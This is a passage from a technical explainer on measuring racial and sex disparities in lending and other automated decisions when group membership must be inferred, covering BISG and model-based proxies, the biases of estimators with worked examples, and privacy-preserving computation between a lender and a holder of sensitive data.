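| STRATA (full name and neighbourhood) | Florida, Georgia and North Carolina, 981,288 | 95.2% | 79.7% | 88.4% | 70.6% |

BISG misses about half of Black voters in both states. Dasanaike's test probably makes BISG look worse than it is in practice, because the test used counties as the location data, and *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (Decter-Frain, 2022) notes that BISG works best with something close to the exact address. The test also favors STRATA, because its voters live in the same states as most of the people in STRATA's training data. Earlier versions of STRATA, trained without loan data, still classified 85–86% of borrowers correctly in a national file of pandemic business loans.

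A single accuracy figure can hide low accuracy for some racial groups. BISG correctly classified 68.2% of the Florida voters in Dasanaike's study, but 84.5% of a sample of local elected officials, about 65% of whom were White. White people's names are generally easier to classify, so a mostly White sample raises overall accuracy.

How an auditor uses the probabilities also affects the estimated share of each group and the measured disparity. Chasalow and colleagues overstated the White share of Florida's electorate by 5.8 percentage points when they assigned each voter to the most likely group, and understated it by 1.4 points when they averaged the probabilities.

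### Who is most often misread as White?

STRATA's published counts show that it misclassified 19% of Black, 18% of Asian, and 9% of Hispanic voters as White. It also misclassified as White half of the voters in an "Other" group that includes American Indians and Alaska Natives, and it classified only 5.6% of that group correctly. Across all non-White voters, it misclassified 17.8% as White, compared with 28.0% for BISG among the voters BISG could score. Chalavadi and colleagues originally reported a rate of 41.8% for BISG but withdrew that figure because it came from a different dataset.

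The risk is greatest for Black people in prosperous areas. In Dasanaike's North Carolina data, BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest. As the hypothetical applicant's move shows, this happens because living in a mostly White neighbourhood shifts the estimate towards White. Dasanaike and Imai attribute much of this pattern to unlisted surnames, for which BISG uses only the neighbourhood. They demonstrated this only for voters with such surnames, about 12% of their sample, and the applicant in the example has a listed surname. Better name data should therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

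Unlisted surnames are also more common among Asian voters (16–18% in the two states) and Hispanic voters (10–12%) than among White voters (6–11%). Some software returns no estimate for people with these surnames. The package that Chalavadi and colleagues used for BISG skipped 10% of voters, and its BIFSG version skipped 22%. An audit that drops people without estimates loses a disproportionate number of people from immigrant families.

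People of mixed ancestry are also hard to identify from a name and address. The census tables behind BISG place about 4% of Americans in a category for non-Hispanic people of two or more races, but few surnames or neighbourhoods clearly indicate that category. Chalavadi and colleagues excluded voters recorded as multiracial from their test, so STRATA's accuracy figures do not cover them.

Taking a spouse's surname can also make the formula's estimate less accurate. A Korean American woman who becomes Mrs Miller, for example, gets the probabilities for people named Miller. The census table reflects such marriages on average, but it cannot identify the individuals. First names help in some of these cases, though Greengard and Gelman cite a study of Medicare patients in which the benefit of first names varied by sex and by race.

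Age matters because the census tables combine all generations. If most older people with a name are White and many younger ones are Hispanic, BISG gives them all the same probability. Osoba and colleagues list poorer performance by age among BISG's known limits. In a small test by Dasanaike, telling a language model each person's age added only 0.3 percentage points.

### Can language models do better?

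Dasanaike gave each model a name, a county and a list of groups, and asked it to choose a group. Gemini 3 Flash classified 83.8% of the Florida voters correctly, nearly 16 points more than BISG. But Gemini was also given first names, which BISG did not use. With only the surname and county, Gemini's accuracy fell to 76.0%, so first names account for half of its lead in Florida and, by the same calculation, nearly two-thirds in North Carolina. Gemini's errors for Black voters did not rise by a statistically significant amount in wealthier areas of North Carolina.

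Memorization could also explain part of the result, because North Carolina's voter file is online and may have been in the models' training data. Florida releases its file only on request, which makes the result there more convincing. A larger model may not help much. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly below Flash on samples of 300 voters in each state, perhaps because many names do not reveal a person's race.

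The models returned a single label without a probability, which is a drawback for an audit. A language model may also associate names with a group without accounting for how common the group is. When Chasalow and colleagues asked a Gemini model to list typical Asian surnames, it included Lee, although most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black.

ℓBISG uses the lists only to sort surnames into clusters. It then calculates how common each cluster is within each racial group by comparing how common the cluster is in places with different racial make-ups. Because there are few Asian Floridians, a Lee in Florida no longer counts as probably Asian. On voter files from Florida and North Carolina, ℓBISG performed about as well as ordinary BISG without using any table of race by surname.

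An auditor who sends applicants' names to an AI company discloses them to another party. Running a model on the auditor's own computers avoids this. Dasanaike trained a small model on Gemini's answers, and it classified 79.7% of 300 Florida voters correctly, compared with 76.2% for BISG. The sample is too small to show which is more accurate.

### Sex and perceived race

When a lender may not ask about sex, the usual substitute is a table of how many men and women have each first name, such as the counts the US Social Security Administration publishes by year of birth. If parents gave a name to 900 girls and 100 boys in 1985, someone with that name and birth year has a 90% chance of being female. An address adds little, since men and women mostly live in the same places.

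The sex that a first name suggests can depend on birth year and country. Leslie shifted from boys to girls during the twentieth century, and Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in the United States. Many Chinese names lose the characters that hint at sex when people write them in the Latin alphabet. Tables that match names to sex do not identify non-binary people.

Photographs capture the race that other people perceive, which may differ from how a person identifies. Perceived race can be the more relevant measure if the decision-maker also sees a photograph. A method that combined photographs with names was right for 88.8% of the local officials mentioned above. Gemini was right for 90.4% of a sample of the same officials, using only a name and a city. Improving on BISG's accuracy therefore does not seem to require collecting photographs.

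### Why the method travels badly

BISG needs two tables, one of race by surname and one of race by neighbourhood. Few countries outside the United States have both, and French law prohibits collecting racial and ethnic data. A country whose census asks about ethnicity may have only the neighbourhood table, and ℓBISG is best suited to that situation.

The inference also depends on names differing between groups. Lebanon's voter file records religious sect, so Dasanaike could test Gemini on 3,500 voters there, 500 from each of seven sects. It correctly identified 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12% of Roman Catholics, whose names may resemble those of other Christians. Accuracy would probably vary similarly in Europe. Surnames may distinguish many Germans of Turkish descent from other Germans, but they do little to distinguish Black Britons with English surnames from other Britons.

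American categories are changing too. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the categories that federal agencies use, merged the questions on race and Hispanic origin and added a category for Middle Eastern and North African people, whom the old standard counted as White. The 2020 surname table uses the old categories, so BISG cannot produce a probability for the new group. An audit that relies on BISG would count Arab and Iranian Americans as White, and any disadvantage they face would make the White group's results look worse. A surname table in the new categories would require a census that uses them, in 2030 at the earliest.

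### Is inference itself an intrusion?

A firm that infers race doesn't have to ask people about it, but it assigns them an answer they never gave. Even someone who deliberately left the question blank is given an estimate, usually without knowing it or having a chance to correct it. If the firm stores the estimate, it creates the sensitive record it avoided by not asking. More accurate methods worsen this problem because their estimates reveal more about the person.

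LinkedIn's engineers reply that an audit needs the estimates only briefly. In their system, as Osoba and colleagues describe it, software calculates each member's probabilities when a test begins, encrypts them immediately and deletes them after adding up the group results. It never writes them to disk or assigns anyone to a single group, and it caps probabilities close to certainty. The engineers rejected an earlier design that would have stored members' survey answers with deliberate errors added, because it still required keeping sensitive data.

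Deleting the estimates protects well against a stolen or misused file. It protects less well against a firm that wants to misuse them, because the census tables are public and anyone with the names and addresses can recalculate the probabilities. Deletion also doesn't give members a say in whether LinkedIn estimates their race. A firm could address this by telling people about the practice and letting them opt out, but the audit would then miss those who did.

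## How wrong can a disparity be when group membership is inferred?

BISG and its variants give an auditor a probability of group membership for each applicant. To measure a disparity, the auditor has to turn those probabilities into an approval rate for each group. The usual methods can miss more than half of a real gap or exaggerate a small one, and a larger sample does not correct the error.

### The two usual estimators

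The threshold estimator assigns a person to a group if their inferred probability of belonging to it passes a cutoff, such as 0.5 or 0.8, and leaves out anyone who does not reach the cutoff for any group. It then compares approval rates as if every assignment were correct.

The weighted estimator keeps everyone. An applicant with an 85% chance of being Black and a 12% chance of being White counts as 0.85 of a Black applicant and 0.12 of a White one. The estimated approval rate for a group is

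Σ pᵢYᵢ / Σ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is applicant i's probability of belonging to the group, and Yᵢ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derived the error of both estimators in a very large sample. For the weighted estimator, a cell is all the applicants who have the same surname and live in the same place. M is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The group's true approval rate is the average of M × Y across all applicants, divided by the group's share of applicants. The weighted estimator does the same calculation with p in place of M.

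Within a cell, p is the same for everyone and equals the average of M. The average of p × Y is therefore the average of M times the average of Y. The average of M × Y is that same product plus the covariance of M and Y, which is negative if the lender approves members less often than other people in the cell. Subtracting one from the other gives

weighted rate − true rate = − (average covariance of M and Y within cells) / (group's share of applicants).

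The covariance in a cell equals p(1 − p) times the difference between members' and non-members' approval rates there. A cell adds nothing to the error if the proxy is certain (p is 0 or 1) or if the lender approves both groups at the same rate. Mixed cells with unequal approval rates add the most. The estimator is weakest at detecting the disparities that most resemble discrimination, because when minority applicants are approved less often than others in the same cell, it overstates their approval rate and understates the majority's, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

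The threshold estimator has two sources of error. Rearranged, Chen and colleagues' formula is

threshold rate − true rate = w × (R₁ − R₀) − m × (R₂ − R₀).

Here w is the share of people assigned to the group who do not belong to it, and m is the share of members the method misses. R₀, R₁ and R₂ are the approval rates of correctly assigned members, wrongly assigned outsiders and missed members. The two terms can reinforce or offset each other, so the result may be too high or too low.

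### One set of data, two explanations

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two neighbourhoods. The auditor knows the racial make-up of each neighbourhood and the number of approvals, but not which applicants belong to the minority.

| Neighbourhood | Minority applicants | Majority applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 800 | 200 | 540 (54%) |
| Hillside | 200 | 800 | 660 (66%) |

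Perhaps approval depends only on group, and the lender approves 50% of minority applicants and 70% of majority applicants. It would then approve 400 + 140 = 540 applicants in Riverside and 100 + 560 = 660 in Hillside, which matches the table.

Approval might instead depend only on neighbourhood, with the lender approving 54% of each group in Riverside and 66% of each group in Hillside. That also matches the table, but the lender would then approve 432 + 132 = 564 of the 1,000 minority applicants and 636 of the 1,000 majority applicants.

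| | Minority rate | Majority rate | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth if approval depends only on group | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 0.71 |
| Truth if approval depends only on neighbourhood | 56.4% | 63.6% | 7.2 points | 0.89 |
| Weighted estimate in both cases | 56.4% | 63.6% | 7.2 points | 0.89 |
| Threshold estimate in both cases (cutoff 0.5) | 54% | 66% | 12 points | 0.82 |
| Regression estimate in both cases | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 0.71 |

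The weighted estimate is exact if approval depends only on neighbourhood. If approval depends only on group, the covariance in each neighbourhood is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.70) = −0.032. Dividing by the minority's share of applicants, 0.5, and reversing the sign gives an error of 6.4 points, so the minority's estimated approval rate is 56.4% when the true rate is 50%. The lender then appears to pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.89, although its true ratio of 0.71 fails.

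The regression estimate comes from fitting a line to outcomes and membership probabilities. Approval falls by 12 points as the probability of being in the minority rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the line falls by 20 points between 0 and 1. It gives an approval rate of 70% for someone certain to be in the majority and 50% for someone certain to be in the minority. This 20-point gap is correct if only group affects approval but nearly three times the true gap if only neighbourhood does, and the threshold estimate is wrong in both cases.

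No test on these data can show which explanation is correct, because both produce the same table. The auditor needs an assumption or more information to choose between them.

An AI model's decision depends entirely on its inputs, so two applicants with identical inputs get the same decision whatever their race. If an auditor could calculate membership probabilities from all of those inputs, the covariance within each cell would be zero and the weighted estimator would be correct. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with mortgage data, simulating approvals from income alone and using income to predict race. But a real credit model may use dozens of inputs, and no census table gives the racial make-up of people with a particular combination of income, debts and payment history.

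### Which way the estimators err

Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which public records give the applicant's race. The records omit names, so they inferred race from the racial make-up of the census tract alone. The threshold estimator overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the weighted estimator understated them.

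The threshold estimator overstated the disparity because it counted mainly Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts dominated by their own group, who had lower approval rates than those living elsewhere. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 made this error worse and increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. The weighted estimator understated the disparity because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

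These results do not carry over to every group or setting. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the threshold estimator could be too high or too low, and the weighted estimator was only slightly too low. The researchers also warn against choosing a threshold of 0.5 just because it did best here. Its error was smaller because two larger errors happened to offset each other.

In a different test, the threshold estimator understated the gap. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of one million North Carolina voters whose race and party registration are on record. Black voters registered as Democrats 54.6 percentage points more often than White voters. With BISG probabilities, the threshold estimator gave a gap of 32.5 points and the weighted estimator gave 24.1. Race strongly predicts party even among neighbours,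 so this is an unusually hard case for both methods. Still, an auditor could not have known in advance that the threshold estimator would understate the gap for voters after overstating it for mortgages.

### Why a more accurate classifier can give a worse answer

Predicting race more accurately won't necessarily make the measured disparity more accurate, because accuracy counts how many people a classifier mislabels, while the disparity also depends on who they are. Suppose 1,000 minority and 1,000 majority applicants have true approval rates of 50% and 70%. A classifier mislabels 20% of each group, and its mistakes are unrelated to approval. The approval rate is then 54% among people labeled as minority and 66% among the rest, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20.

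A second classifier mislabels 10% of each group. But the 100 minority applicants it labels as majority all got loans, and the 100 majority applicants it labels as minority were all rejected. The measured approval rates are 40% for the minority and 80% for the majority, a gap of 40 points. This classifier labels 90% of people correctly, compared with 80% for the first, but its estimate of the gap is off by 20 points instead of 8.

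The example is extreme, but BISG makes this kind of mistake when it misclassifies Black people in prosperous areas as White. The first classifier's mistakes are also easier to correct for. If an auditor knows that it mislabels 20% of each group regardless of outcome, the measured gap is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the true one, so dividing the measured gap of 12 by 0.6 gives the true gap of 20.

McCartan and colleagues found that using census blocks instead of counties raised BISG's accuracy from 76.2% to 79.6% but only slightly improved the disparity estimates. They consider calibration more important. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people given a 70% chance of being Black are Black. Adding first names may make the predictions sharper but less well calibrated, because it requires another doubtful independence assumption. The weighted estimator also needs probabilities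 that are right on average among approved applicants and among rejected ones, which even perfect calibration across all applicants doesn't guarantee, as the two neighbourhoods show.

### Reporting a range

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved that proxies generally cannot determine a disparity. They proposed reporting every value consistent with the data, and applied this to mortgage lending and drug dosing.

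Riverside has 540 approvals and 200 majority applicants, so between 340 and 540 of its approvals went to minority applicants. In Hillside, the lender approved between 0 and 200 minority applicants. In total, it approved between 340 and 740 of the 1,000 minority applicants, and the rest of its 1,200 approvals went to the majority. The minority approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 52 percentage points below the majority rate to 28 points above it.

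That range is valid but not very useful, since it does not show which group has the higher approval rate. Better proxies narrow it. If Riverside were 95% minority and Hillside 5%, with true approval rates still at 50% for the minority and 70% for the majority, the same calculation would put the minority between 8 and 28 points behind. The range also narrows if the auditor can justify further assumptions.

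Elzayn, Black and colleagues show in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* that the true gap lies between the weighted and regression estimates if two conditions hold. On average, minority applicants must do no better than majority applicants with the same inferred probability of being in the minority. Within each group, people with a higher inferred probability must also do no better than people with a lower one. In the example, the gap would then lie between 7.2 and 20 points, with one of the two explanations at each end. If both conditions are reversed, the upper and lower bounds swap. If only one is reversed, the two estimates are either both too high or both too low.

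The second condition matters because the regression estimate counts any effect of neighbourhood as an effect of group. Its error is the average covariance between outcome and inferred probability among people of the same group, divided by the variance of the probabilities. If only neighbourhood affects the outcome, this error adds 12.8 points to the true gap of 7.2.

To check the conditions, the auditor needs some people whose group is known. A small subset may be enough, because the auditor only has to find the direction of each relationship. In tests on voter records and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, the resulting bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods.

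The approach generalizes a result from *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2025). The US Internal Revenue Service does not collect taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it with BISG and matched some taxpayers to voter records that state it. They concluded that the agency audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Even the lower end of this range is a large disparity, so the uncertainty does not affect the main finding. However, the bounds depend on whether the conditions that held for matched voters also hold for taxpayers in general.

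Elzayn and colleagues extend the bounds to gaps in error rates, such as the share of creditworthy applicants whom a lender wrongly rejects. The auditor does the same two calculations using only creditworthy applicants. The inferred probabilities then have to be right for that subset, which is hard to achieve. If 40% of a neighbourhood's residents belong to a minority but only 30% of its creditworthy applicants do, census-based probabilities will be too high.

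### Comparing surnames within a neighbourhood

McCartan and colleagues try to get the missing information from surnames. Suppose Riverside's applicants have only two surnames. Among the 800 people with the first, 90% belong to the minority, and among the 200 with the second, 40% do.

| Surname in Riverside | Minority share | Approval rate if only group matters | Approval rate if only neighbourhood matters |
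|---|---|---|---|
| First (800 people) | 90% | 52% | 54% |
| Second (200 people) | 40% | 62% | 54% |

The two explanations now predict different results. If people with the second surname are approved more often than their neighbours with the first, group matters within the neighbourhood. The auditor can then solve for the two group rates. Approval rises by 10 points as the minority share falls by 50 points, which implies a 20-point gap and rates of 50% and 70%. Real data contain thousands of surnames and only about six groups, so there are far more equations than unknowns.

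The researchers' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), starts with BISG probabilities and uses them to estimate how often each group has the outcome in each area. It then updates each person's probabilities using their own outcome. For example, being a registered Democrat in North Carolina raises the estimated probability that a person is Black. The software repeats these steps until the estimates settle. On the voter data, BIRDiE estimated the gap at 48.5 points. That is still 6 points too low, but the error is 80% smaller than the weighted estimator's.

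BIRDiE assumes that a surname does not help predict the outcome once race and place are known. Discrimination based on names would break this assumption, as might a hiring model that reads names on CVs. National origin can break it too. An Asian American named Gupta probably has Indian ancestry, and Indian Americans have higher incomes than many other Asian Americans, so surnames may help predict loan approval among Asian Americans. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into finer ethnic groups and checking whether the estimate changes. This can expose a problem, but auditors cannot prove from the data that the assumption holds.

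Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, offer a simpler alternative for lenders. They regress approvals on BISG probabilities, as in the two-neighbourhood example, and prove that the result is correct if surname and place affect approval only through race. The condition on place is hard to meet in lending because neighbourhoods differ in income and wealth. In their simulation, the regression did worse than the simpler estimators once living in one area changed the chance of approval by about 30 percentage points. Their fallback is to infer race from surnames alone, which removes the condition on place but makes the estimates noisier.

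The method was tested on 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023, where the true Black–White impact ratio was 0.87. The weighted estimator's typical error in that ratio was 10.6 percentage points, and the best version of the new method cut this to 2.2. All the simpler estimators made approval rates look more equal than they were.

Mortgage records do not include surnames, so the researchers, who work at the company Stratyfy, generated them at random from each applicant's race. This favored the new method in the test because the generated surnames met its assumption by design. Part of the improvement also came from a separate adjustment for applicants' incomes. Standard BISG assumed that applicants had the same racial make-up as the region, which is 45% Hispanic, but only 17% of applicants were Hispanic. The income adjustment lowered the assumed share to 26%. Any lender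 whose applicants differ from the general population could make this adjustment, whichever estimator it uses.

### Learning from people whose group is known

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use the decision itself as a clue to race. An auditor can calculate a group's approval rate from its share of approvals:

group's approval rate = (group's share of approvals × overall approval rate) / (group's share of applicants).

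If approval depends only on group in the two neighbourhoods, minority applicants received 500 of the 1,200 approvals, or 41.7%. The formula then gives a minority approval rate of 0.417 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 50%, which is correct. The weighted estimator in effect puts their share of approvals at 47%, because it assigns approved and rejected Riverside applicants the same 80% chance of being in the minority.

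The researchers therefore train their models on records that include both race and outcome. One version estimates the racial make-up of the people with each outcome in each place, then adds surname information. The other feeds the outcome, the BISG probabilities and details such as income into a machine learning model. They prove that the disparity estimate is correct if the model gets each group's share of approvals and share of rejections right on average, even if it is often wrong about individuals.

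The same formula shows why small groups are hard to measure. If a group makes up 10% of applicants and the lender approves 80% of everyone, a one-percentage-point error in the group's share of approvals becomes an eight-point error in its approval rate.

In a test on about 1.46 million mortgage records from five eastern states, the machine learning version estimated approval rates more accurately than BISG for all four groups studied. But it was trained on 70% of those records, about a million, in which the applicant's race was known. An auditor with that much data could compare approval rates by race directly. The method is more useful when the records with known race come from elsewhere, such as an earlier year or a similar lender, but its accuracy then depends on whether the two sets of applicants are alike.

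Quantification methods, which Fabris and colleagues apply to fairness audits, also estimate a group's share of approvals. A basic version corrects a classifier's count for its known error rates. If the classifier labels a share q of approved applicants as minority, correctly labels a share t of minority applicants, and wrongly labels a share f of majority applicants, the corrected share is

(q − f) / (t − f).

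Suppose the classifier labels everyone in Riverside as minority. Then q is 540 / 1,200 = 45%, t is 80% and f is 20%, and the corrected share is 41.7%. This correction gives the same approval rates as the regression because both assume that classification errors are unrelated to approval. If approval depends only on neighbourhood, the classifier correctly labels 77% of approved minority applicants and wrongly labels 17% of approved majority applicants. With those rates, the correction gives the correct share, 47%. An auditor should therefore measure the error rates separately for approved and rejected applicants, which again requires some people whose group is known.

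### Inferred race in a regression audit

Many audits go beyond comparing averages and use regression to test whether a disparity remains after accounting for legitimate factors such as age. These audits treat each person's inferred race as if it were a fact. Colorado's draft insurance rule contemplates this type of test. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) examines how using inferred race affects the results.

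Researchers took 1.85 million North Carolina voters with self-reported race and gave each one the average monthly car insurance premium for people of the same age group, sex and ZIP code. All the premiums were for a driver of a 2017 Honda Accord with good credit and a clean record, so racial differences could come only from age, sex and where people live. The researchers then used first name, surname and ZIP code to assign each voter to the most likely racial group, and compared the results.

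| Extra monthly premium compared with White voters | Self-reported race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.77 |

Inferred race overstated the gap for Black voters by 29% and understated the other two. Mislabelling by itself should have made the groups look more alike, because it mixes them. About 22% of the voters labelled Black were White, and about 32% of Black voters were labelled White. Xin and colleagues calculate that this mixing alone would have reduced the Black–White gap from $2.66 to $1.71.

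The estimated disparity grew because errors in inferred race were related to each area's racial make-up. Black voters whom the method labelled correctly lived disproportionately in heavily Black ZIP codes, where premiums were higher, while those it labelled White tended to live in areas with lower premiums. The threshold estimator exaggerated the mortgage gaps for the same reason.

The distortion remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment. With these controls, the gap for Black voters was $1.74 using self-reported race and $2.27 using inferred race. The researchers advise treating such tests as a diagnostic rather than a definitive measure of discrimination. Because the premiums in this dataset depend mostly on location, Chen and colleagues' formula suggests that the weighted estimator would have done better. That advantage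 could disappear with an insurer's real prices, which also reflect credit history and driving records.

### When the auditor sees only totals

Outside researchers who audit online advertising have even less data. To test whether a platform's algorithm steers ads by race, they run two ads at the same time to the same audience, such as ads for two jobs that mostly attract different groups. Competition from other advertisers and differences in who is online affect both ads equally, so a difference in who sees them points to the algorithm. But the platform reports only totals, so they cannot apply the weighted estimator or BIRDiE to individual viewers.

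Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied what happens when auditors infer the race of the target audience in such a test. They measured inference error on a real population and then simulated ads, because nobody can set how biased a platform's algorithm is and running enough real ads would cost too much. Ignoring the inference error led the audit to miss bias when few people saw the ads or when the bias was small, both of which are common in practice.

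Suppose 60% of the people who see one ad are Black, compared with 50% for another, and that for each ad the inferred labels are wrong for 20% of Black viewers and 20% of other viewers. The measured shares are then 56% and 50%, a difference of 6 points instead of 10. With 500 viewers per ad, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 6.2 points, so an auditor using inferred labels would miss bias that they would detect with correct labels.

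Imana and colleagues model how errors in the target audience carry over to the people who see each ad, and adjust the comparison to account for them. In their simulations, the corrected audit detected bias that the uncorrected one missed. But a correction can't fully replace a larger sample. In the hypothetical audit, dividing the 6-point difference by 0.6 restores the true 10 points but also widens the margin of error to just over 10, so the auditor would need more viewers to be confident that the difference was real.

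## How can two organisations compute a disparity without showing each other their data?

Secure multi-party computation lets two parties combine people's groups, whether known or inferred, with the decisions about them, without either party seeing the combined records. Suppose a lender holds the decisions on its applicants, and a separate organisation, the attribute holder, has the same people's answers to a survey about race. They want each group's approval rate and nothing else. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) designed a system for this kind of computation with the Spanish job platform InfoJobs. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, they state that no party should learn anything about another's input beyond what the result implies.

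### Splitting a value into random shares

Secret sharing splits a value into pieces that look random until someone combines them. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) proposes that people split their own sensitive attributes this way, sending one piece to the firm and the other to a regulator. Neither then holds the attribute in readable form.

The software records an applicant as 1 if they belong to group A and 0 if they don't. It does arithmetic modulo 101, so 101 counts as 0, 102 as 1, and so on. For an applicant in group A, the browser picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 29, and gives it to the regulator. It gives the lender 73, because 73 + 29 = 102, which counts as 1. The lender can't tell from the 73 whether the applicant belongs to group A, because the same 73 would stand for 0 if the regulator's number were 28.

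| Applicant | In group A? | Lender's share | Regulator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 73 | 29 |
| Second | 0 | 15 | 86 |
| Third | 1 | 60 | 42 |
| Total, modulo 101 | 2 | 47 | 56 |

Each party adds up its own column without contacting the other. The two totals add up to 47 + 56 = 103, which counts as 2, the number of applicants in group A. Neither total alone reveals that number.

Counting the approvals in group A is harder. Suppose the lender approved the first and third applicants. It can add its own shares for those two, but the regulator would have to add its shares for the same two applicants, and the lender can't identify them without revealing its decisions. Instead, the parties have to multiply each person's group value by the decision while keeping both numbers hidden, which requires exchanging messages.

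A standard method uses random numbers prepared in advance. The parties hold shares of two random numbers, u and v, and of their product, w, but neither party knows the numbers themselves. To multiply a group value x by a decision y, they reveal x − u and y − v to each other. This discloses nothing about x or y, because u and v are random. The product is then

xy = (x − u)(y − v) + (x − u)v + (y − v)u + w.

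Both parties know the two differences and hold shares of everything else on the right-hand side, so each can calculate its own share of xy. For example, if x = 1, y = 1, u = 5 and v = 7, the sum is 24 − 28 − 30 + 35 = 1, which equals xy. Every multiplication uses up a fresh set of random numbers, and preparing them can take longer than the audit itself.

### Matching two lists of people

If a separate organisation holds the sensitive attributes, the two organisations first have to find the people who appear on both their lists. If they each scrambled the names with the same public formula and compared the results, anyone with a list of likely names could scramble those too and look for matches. Private set intersection prevents this by using secret keys.

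The version that Osoba and colleagues describe encrypts every identifier twice, using a method that gives the same result whichever key is applied first. Raising numbers to secret powers has this property. Suppose an applicant's email address becomes the number 2, the lender's secret power is 3 and the attribute holder's is 5, and both work modulo 23. If the lender goes first, it turns 2 into 8, and the attribute holder turns 8 into 16. If the attribute holder goes first, it turns 2 into 9, and the lender turns 9 into 16. Both orders give 2¹⁵ modulo 23, so the same person always ends up with the same code. Real systems use elliptic curves, which make the secret power far harder to recover from the codes than in this example.

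The attribute holder encrypts its list and sends it to the lender, which encrypts each entry again, shuffles the list and returns it. The lender also sends its own list, encrypted once. The attribute holder adds the second layer of encryption and looks for codes that appear in both lists. Because the lender shuffled the list, the attribute holder can't use the order of the rows to work out which of its own people matched, but it does learn how many did. The method only matches identical identifiers, so an applicant who gave the two organisations different email addresses is left out of the audit.

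Each row contains the code and its encrypted group data or decision. After joining the rows, the attribute holder deletes the codes, which the calculation no longer needs.

### Averaging outcomes that nobody can read

Additive homomorphic encryption lets the attribute holder total the lender's decisions without reading them. In its simplest form, the Paillier cryptosystem, which LinkedIn uses, encrypts a number m as

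(1 + n)ᵐ × rⁿ modulo n²,

where n is the product of two large secret primes and r is a fresh random number. Multiplying two encrypted numbers adds their exponents, so encryptions of 3 and 4 produce an encryption of 7. Raising an encryption of 3 to the power of 5 produces an encryption of 15. The attribute holder can therefore add encrypted numbers and multiply them by numbers it knows, which is all that the sums in the weighted estimator require.

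Suppose three matched applicants have probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 of belonging to group A, and that the lender approved the first and third. The weighted estimator divides 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 by 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.5, which gives an approval rate of 0.87 for group A.

To compute the same result under encryption, the lender encrypts the outcomes 1, 0 and 1 with its own key and sends them along with three encrypted 1s. Paillier encryption works with whole numbers, so the attribute holder multiplies its probabilities by ten to get 8, 2 and 5. It weights the encrypted outcomes by these numbers and adds them, which produces an encryption of 13. Doing the same with the encrypted 1s produces an encryption of 15. It then multiplies both totals by the same random number, say 7, and returns them. The lender decrypts 91 and 105 and divides the first by the second to get 0.87.

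Osoba and colleagues use the random factor to hide both totals from the party that decrypts them, but it often fails. The lender can reduce 91/105 to its lowest terms, 13/15, and read off the totals. This gives the exact totals whenever they have no common factor, which is true of about 61% of pairs of large random whole numbers. Otherwise, the lender gets the totals divided by their common factor, which is usually small. The totals describe a group and not a person, so the leak matters mainly in small audits. To avoid it, the attribute holder can add a different random number to each total and have the lender decrypt the disguised totals and send them back. The attribute holder then subtracts the random numbers and announces only a rounded rate.

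The attribute holder also sees the membership probabilities of the matched rows. If only one family with a rare surname lives in a neighbourhood, that family's probabilities could identify it and reveal that the lender has a record of it. LinkedIn's attribute team therefore deletes its original table before the matching begins.

### Division, comparisons and significance tests

Additive homomorphic encryption cannot divide one encrypted number by another, so the lender divides after decryption. Comparing encrypted numbers is also a problem. Ordinary software checks whether a score exceeds 650 and then follows one of two paths, but software working on an encrypted score has to compute both, and the amount of computation grows quickly. An audit can usually avoid this because the lender can read its own scores, so it can make the comparison first and encrypt only the resulting 1 or 0.

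Standard significance tests need squares and square roots, so Osoba and colleagues use the bootstrap instead. They draw about 1,000 random samples, with replacement, from the matched rows and calculate each group's rate in every sample, which takes only sums and a final division. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. This multiplies the work by about 1,000, but many computers can share it. An audit of plain approval rates often doesn't need the bootstrap. If the auditor knows who belongs to which group and the parties agree to reveal group sizes, the standard error formula from the loan example needs only each group's size and rate.

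Rearranging a calculation like this can introduce mistakes that go unnoticed, because nobody can inspect the encrypted steps. Osoba and colleagues tested their most complicated measure on artificial data with known answers, and the encrypted results were within 0.0003 of those answers.

Secret sharing can handle division and comparisons directly, but slowly. Kilbertus and colleagues call division "prohibitively expensive" and avoid it when training a model, because training repeats the same steps thousands of times. An audit divides only a few times, at the end, so *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) divides the shares themselves, which keeps even the group sizes hidden.

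### Semi-honest and malicious parties

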